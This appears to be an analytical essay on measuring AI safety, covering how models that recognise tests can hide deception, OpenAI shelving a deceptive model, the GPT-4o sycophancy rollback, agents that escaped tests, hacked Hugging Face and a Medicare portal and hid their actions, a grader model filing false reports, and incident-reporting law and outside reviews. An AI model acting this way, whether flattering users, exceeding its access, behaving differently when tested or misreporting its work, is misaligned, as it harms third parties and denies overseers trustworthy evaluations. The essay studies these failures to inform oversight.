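The distortion is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a model deceives its user in a certain share of the situations that it takes to be real, and never in those that it recognises as tests. Then:

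observed deception = true deception × (1 − share of tests recognised)

If a model's true rate of deception is 10%, but it recognises half of the tests and behaves honestly in those, testers will observe deception in 5% of all tests. If the next version has the same tendency to deceive but recognises 90% of the tests, they will observe deception in 1%, which would look to the developer like an 80% improvement.

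To correct for this, testers would need to know how many tests the model recognised. They can count how often it mentions being tested in its written reasoning, but that gives only a minimum, because it may recognise a test without mentioning it. The count also applies only to the tests used, since a crude scenario is easier to recognise than one copied from real work.

Recognising a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that a model doing something alarming in an experiment may be playing the part it thinks the experimenters expect. They don't find this reassuring, because developers who can't tell which warnings are real may dismiss all of them. They also expect models to stop mistaking tests for reality, and worrying behaviour might then disappear from the tests while the tendency remained.

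Evidence that a model has an ability is much less vulnerable to this problem. A model can't fake breaking into a network when the testers check for the password, though it can fail on purpose. The Zero Energy result would stand even if GPT-6.2 Astra had known throughout that the company was invented. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is less informative, and AISI notes that the model might have succeeded with more time or different prompts. Tests of honesty are the most vulnerable, because a deceptive model can pass by behaving well.

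### The model that OpenAI did not release

In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its upcoming Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI later released GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections.

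OpenAI went further with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to launch the model in October, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not release it. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users asked without checking with them. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier described the model as state-of-the-art in areas including software engineering and science. Dropping a strong product weeks before launch is expensive, so this is better evidence that tests affect decisions than a published promise to take them seriously.

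It is harder to judge whether the decision was good, because nobody can observe what GPT-6.1 Astra would have done if released. If it would have caused little trouble, OpenAI gave up a useful product for little benefit. The evidence of deception is still more persuasive than a clean result would have been, because the model showed deception even though it may have recognised some of the tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about seven weeks later. It must have thought the new model met the standard, but outsiders can't tell from the release whether further training had removed the deception or made it harder to detect.

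The public also hears a skewed selection of results, because a cancelled launch makes the news while a model that barely passes goes on sale like any other. Outsiders cannot tell how strict the standard is without the scores of the models that passed.

OpenAI sets that standard itself, and it also wrote the definition of "critical" for cyberattacks. A model is critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra in this category, and AISI's test supports the rating, particularly on the second criterion.

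AISI tested the model from 10 to 13 November, a few days before its launch, and published its findings about two weeks afterwards. The model went on sale even though an outside body had found evidence for the company's highest danger rating. OpenAI argues that the rating describes the model without its safeguards. According to Thesis9, OpenAI launched the public version with tighter limits on help with cyberattacks and reserved a more permissive one for approved security specialists. That defence is reasonable if the safeguards work, but AISI had switched them off, so its result doesn't show whether they do. The refusal rates OpenAI has published for GPT-6 Astra come from its own tests.

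OpenAI has more reason than AISI to want a good score, like the local staff who tested their own airport checkpoints, but it has also published results that were bad for business. The most useful measurement would be an outside test of the model as customers receive it, with attackers who can make repeated attempts. To test for deception, an outside team could write scenarios OpenAI has never seen and run them on both the rejected model and its replacement. AISI's work before the November launch shows that this kind of access is possible, but OpenAI would also have to grant it for a model it has decided not to sell.

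### Rehearsing an AI crisis

A red team can find a dangerous ability without showing whether anyone is ready to respond to it. Governments and companies test readiness with tabletop exercises, in which the people who would handle an emergency talk through an invented one. In 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held two exercises on security incidents involving AI systems, with AI companies and other agencies. In January 2025 it published a playbook, drawing on both exercises, for sharing information about such incidents.

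The exercises changed a written plan, but that is far from showing that anyone would respond faster in a real emergency, since sharing information under the playbook is voluntary. The scenarios also concerned fairly familiar security incidents rather than a model that its developers could no longer control. Like the war games, the exercises could show participants a problem they had overlooked, such as not knowing whom to call, but not how likely the emergency was.

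A company could get more feedback from the exercise by measuring, for example, how long staff take to withdraw a model's access to outside systems. It could then change the procedure and repeat the exercise months later with different staff and no warning. A shorter time would show that the new procedure was quicker to carry out, but not that staff would recognise a real emergency in time to use it.

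## Incident reports, outside review and natural experiments in AI safety

Tests before release mostly catch faults that someone thought to look for. Sheahan (2026), writing for OpenAI in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, accepts that some failures appear only once the public uses a model. Developers therefore also have to learn from failures after they happen, as counterterrorism agencies do.

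### The update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew the update within days. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI first published a short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then, a week after releasing the update, published a much fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared the fuller account to a good post-mortem of a software outage.

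OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write answers, scoring them with several reward signals, and making high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory, and a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

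| Check before launch | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by expert staff | Some thought the model felt slightly off |
| Specific test for sycophancy | None in the launch process |

OpenAI judges user trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the updated model on the same kind of ratings. A model that had learned to win approval was therefore likely to pass the trial, a flaw that OpenAI's account doesn't point out.

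OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' doubts and later called this the wrong decision. The doubts seem clearer in hindsight than they were at the time, since the testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI also doesn't report how often testers had doubts about updates that turned out fine. If they had doubts about every update, those doubts could not have helped OpenAI decide whether to stop this one.

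By Sunday 27 April, two days after the release, OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about a day. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to the judgement of hands-on testers, and announce even small updates. It also promised to block launches over behaviour such as deception, even when the measurements looked good.

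Outsiders can confirm the rollback, but most of the other promises concern internal decisions. The best public evidence that OpenAI kept the last one is its refusal, seventeen months later, to release GPT-6.1 Astra after finding deception. By then OpenAI had also had much worse incidents to learn from, so the 2025 post-mortem may have had little to do with that decision. A critic's essay, *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, counts GPT-4o as the first of at least three separate training failures and argues that the restored version continued to harm some users' mental health. If so, the rollback removed the worst version but left a milder form of the fault.

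### Nineteen cases of misbehaving agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People familiar with the investigation said OpenAI noticed only well after others had contained the threat and alerted the FBI (iTnews, *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*). In August, OpenAI disclosed that agents had also broken into its own systems during tests and had sometimes tried to hide what they did (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked*, 2026).

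OpenAI did not disclose every incident it knew about. In September, outside researchers showed that its agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for programmers. The researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the site's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI said it had not disclosed the episode because it resembled ones it had already shared (Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). It promised disclosure standards, and later that month it disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026).

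By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes several. One internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused it access. Another used someone else's cryptocurrency to pay for something during a test. Both models went ahead even though their written reasoning included doubts about whether the action was ethical or permitted. In the most recent case, on 6 October, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to submit false reports about its findings.

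The grading may be part of the cause. In the hospital case, an automated grader did not consistently flag the misbehaviour and marked some of the responses correct. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks this is how agents learn to cheat, because training rewards any cheating that the grader misses. OpenAI has since improved its grading, cut models off from the live internet during training and testing, and extended its monitoring to all such runs. In August it also began to require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, according to a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes. The incidents therefore changed how OpenAI works as well as what it publishes.

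The count of 19, like the number of reports pilots submit, is not a reliable measure of safety. It includes only the incidents OpenAI found and chose to publish, and the cluster in May and June may partly reflect which records OpenAI searched. Public accounts often give too little detail for outsiders to judge how serious an incident was, as METR found when collecting them for *Documented AI Agent Incidents*.

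### The Medicare breach

One OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of a public model, and its task was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament:

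| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has heard | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister makes it public | 97 |

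OpenAI found the breach while searching through billions of past training and test runs. It emailed an address for tips from the public, where nobody at the agency noticed the message for almost 36 hours. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). He also said that the agent was not believed to have reached any personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). Three other government systems might also be affected (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, 2026). The government set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review and now has a stronger case for the AI safety law it plans to introduce in 2027.

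The two longest delays need different remedies. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the breach, a delay that better monitoring could shorten. It then took another 29 days to tell the agency, and a legal deadline could reduce that. But a deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident wouldn't shorten the first delay, and could discourage the company from looking for incidents.

### What the law requires

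California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include a loss of control that kills or injures someone, but a model's deception of its developer to get around controls counts only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and, as later amended, is due to take effect in January 2027.

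The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Such incidents include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

The Hugging Face breach showed how high these thresholds are. California officials said it did not have to be reported under the state's law, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026. OpenAI did notify the EU, but EU rules require neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. Both regimes focus on harm that has already happened, so they leave out most of the near misses that aviation learns from. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine reporting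 systems in other dangerous industries, counts near misses as incidents but notes that there was still no agreed definition by July 2025.

American air-crash investigators can subpoena records, secure the wreckage and question witnesses, and courts can't use their finding of probable cause in a lawsuit for damages. No body appears to have the same combination of powers and legal protection for AI incidents. The European Commission comes closest, since it can demand documents from a company and examine its models. But it can also fine the company, which gives staff a reason not to volunteer information.

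Congress can issue subpoenas, as the 9/11 Commission could. In August 2026, 51 House Democrats asked OpenAI and Anthropic to explain how their agents had escaped tests and hacked other companies (Stanciuc (2026), *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). By September, the Senate was investigating OpenAI, according to International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026). A congressional inquiry can uncover a great deal about one event, but it doesn't create a permanent staff to investigate later ones.

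### Proposals for an investigator

In 2024, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed an independent agency to investigate AI incidents. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) argued for a legally required incident system, treating advanced AI as a security-critical industry like nuclear power and aviation. The breaches of 2026 brought the idea into politics. In September, experts called for a new federal agency (Common Dreams, *'Urgency Is Real'*, 2026), and in November, members of both parties proposed a review board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, 2026).

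The United States tried something similar with the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the government set up in 2022. The board investigated major hacks but could not subpoena anyone, and the government dismissed its members in January 2025. A new board without subpoena power would depend on companies to volunteer evidence against themselves.

One objection to letting in outside investigators is that incident records can contain trade secrets, and sometimes enough detail for someone to repeat the attack. This is a good reason to limit what investigators publish, but a weaker reason to keep them out.

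Liability is harder to deal with, because a company that expects victims or regulators to sue will have its lawyers vet every sentence it gives an investigator. GovAI proposes trying out safe harbours, which would protect companies that report early and candidly. Pilots get limited immunity for similar reasons, though not for accidents or crimes. If a safe harbour for AI companies also covered serious harm, it would protect careless companies and leave their victims worse off.

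Investigations may also be too slow. Air-crash investigations often take more than a year, whereas OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and selling GPT-6.2 Astra by November. A final report might concern a model that nobody uses any more. It could still be useful, because the faults OpenAI identified were in its grading, monitoring and security, which carry over from one model to the next. Investigators can also issue urgent recommendations before they finish.

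An AI investigator would have one advantage over an air-crash investigator, because a company can keep an exact copy of the model and a record of everything it did, and can run the copy again. GovAI therefore wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve. It also wants better ways to tell whose agent did what, and wants reporting to cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use, where many of the 2026 cases occurred.

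Companies already have a voluntary agreement to share some information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but the Future of Life Institute (2025) found it unclear how they use the agreement.

### What outside reviewers could see

Companies also write reports arguing that their models are safe enough, and some let outsiders check the argument. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, first did this for Anthropic in October 2025. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes by itself that contribute to a later catastrophe. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the unredacted report, a draft internal critique and samples of test data, and interviewed key staff. As Anthropic revised its report, METR's list of problems fell from 6 significant and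 17 minor ones to 3 significant and 9 minor ones, and METR agreed with the report's conclusion.

It did the same for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was very low but not negligible, and criticises much of the reasoning. METR's main worry was that the model might have recognised tests as artificial. It also objected to Anthropic's use of a staff survey. Anthropic had reported that none of 16 employees thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Three had first called this likely and two had thought it already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR worried that they had felt pressure. If Anthropic followed up only with those five, the result would be biased even without pressure, because nobody would have checked for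 mistakes in the other direction.

METR admitted that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. OpenAI's experience that summer suggests that the lack of a major incident was weaker evidence than it seemed. Several of OpenAI's incidents went undiscovered for two months or more, so a few weeks without a known incident may just mean that nobody has looked yet. Users would probably notice some failures in a public model sooner, but perhaps not careful sabotage.

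Another review, METR (2026), examines Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the evidence inadequate and would probably have disagreed with the claim on that evidence alone. It accepted the claim because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in a key field.

In all three reviews, METR criticised Anthropic's argument but accepted its conclusion. The conclusions may have been right. The reviews improved Anthropic's reasoning, but they don't show what would happen if METR rejected a conclusion that Anthropic needed. In the early 2026 review, Anthropic could redact sensitive details under a nondisclosure agreement and could also veto publication. It used these powers only to have one minor point reworded. The IMF's evaluation office, by comparison, answers to a board that can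 order management to respond.

METR got better terms for a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR tested internal models and could read the models' written reasoning. The companies decided which of their non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

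Reviewers still can't see problems the company itself hasn't noticed. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, notes that the company also disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not. A law could take that choice away from companies, and OpenAI has backed a bill that would require independent audits (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

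### Controlled experiments on models

Economists look for natural experiments because they can't rerun a country's history with a different interest rate. AI researchers can come close to such a rerun by copying a model, changing one part of the training for one copy, training both and comparing them. Some of the difference may be random, but researchers can repeat the training to measure how much results vary by chance. For example, OpenAI can test whether the thumbs-up signal made GPT-4o sycophantic by training the same model without that signal.

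The GPT-4o update also shows the limits of testing changes one at a time. OpenAI had tested the changes separately, but the problem seems to have come from combining them. Three changes can be combined in 8 ways, including the version with none of them, and ten changes in 1,024. Companies won't train a thousand full-sized models to check every combination, but they can test combinations on smaller models if the fault also appears in those.

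Companies can run randomised trials on people too, by giving some users the new model and others the old one. These trials measure how a model affects its users over a few days or weeks. They can't measure what happens once everyone has the model, including criminals, employers and rival companies, because those wider effects reach the comparison group too.

### Where AI safety still needs natural experiments

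To study those wider effects, researchers need a place or group that got a model or a rule later than others for reasons unrelated to the effects. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), the economists Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied a company that introduced an AI assistant to 5,172 customer-support agents in stages. The assistant raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15% on average. Kreitmeir and Raschky studied Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023. Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while use of tools for bypassing censorship rose.

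Both studies measured work rather than safety, though the Italian one shows that people may evade a restriction within days. Few studies from 2025 and 2026 seem to use staggered releases or rules to measure accidents or misuse. Serious incidents are rare, and companies often release a model in most countries at once.

The new laws won't make this much easier. California's reporting rules started a year before New York's, but this doesn't create a natural experiment because both apply to the same few companies and models, leaving no separate group for comparison. A reporting law also changes the share of incidents that companies report. Suppose companies have 100 incidents a year and report 10% of them, and a law then cuts incidents to 60 and raises reporting to 50%. Reported incidents would triple from 10 to 30, even though actual incidents fell by 40%.

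Pauses are even harder to learn from. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues. In December, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of a six-week delay.

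Nobody has observed this effect, and probably nobody ever will. Release dates move by weeks for many other reasons, as when OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, so a difference of two or three days would be undetectable. Anthropic also chose the delay based on its own view of the risks, much as a central bank raises rates because it expects inflation. Even a large change in the pace of AI after January would therefore be weak evidence about the delay's effect.

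Anthropic can still find out whether the delay achieved its immediate purpose. It could write down before January which security and alignment tests it expects to pass, then publish the results. Amodei also announced that Anthropic will, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. If it gave the model to a randomly chosen half of its research teams on the first day and to the rest on the fifteenth, it could measure how much the wait slows them down. But this would give up part of the precaution, and teams that share their results would make the comparison less reliable.
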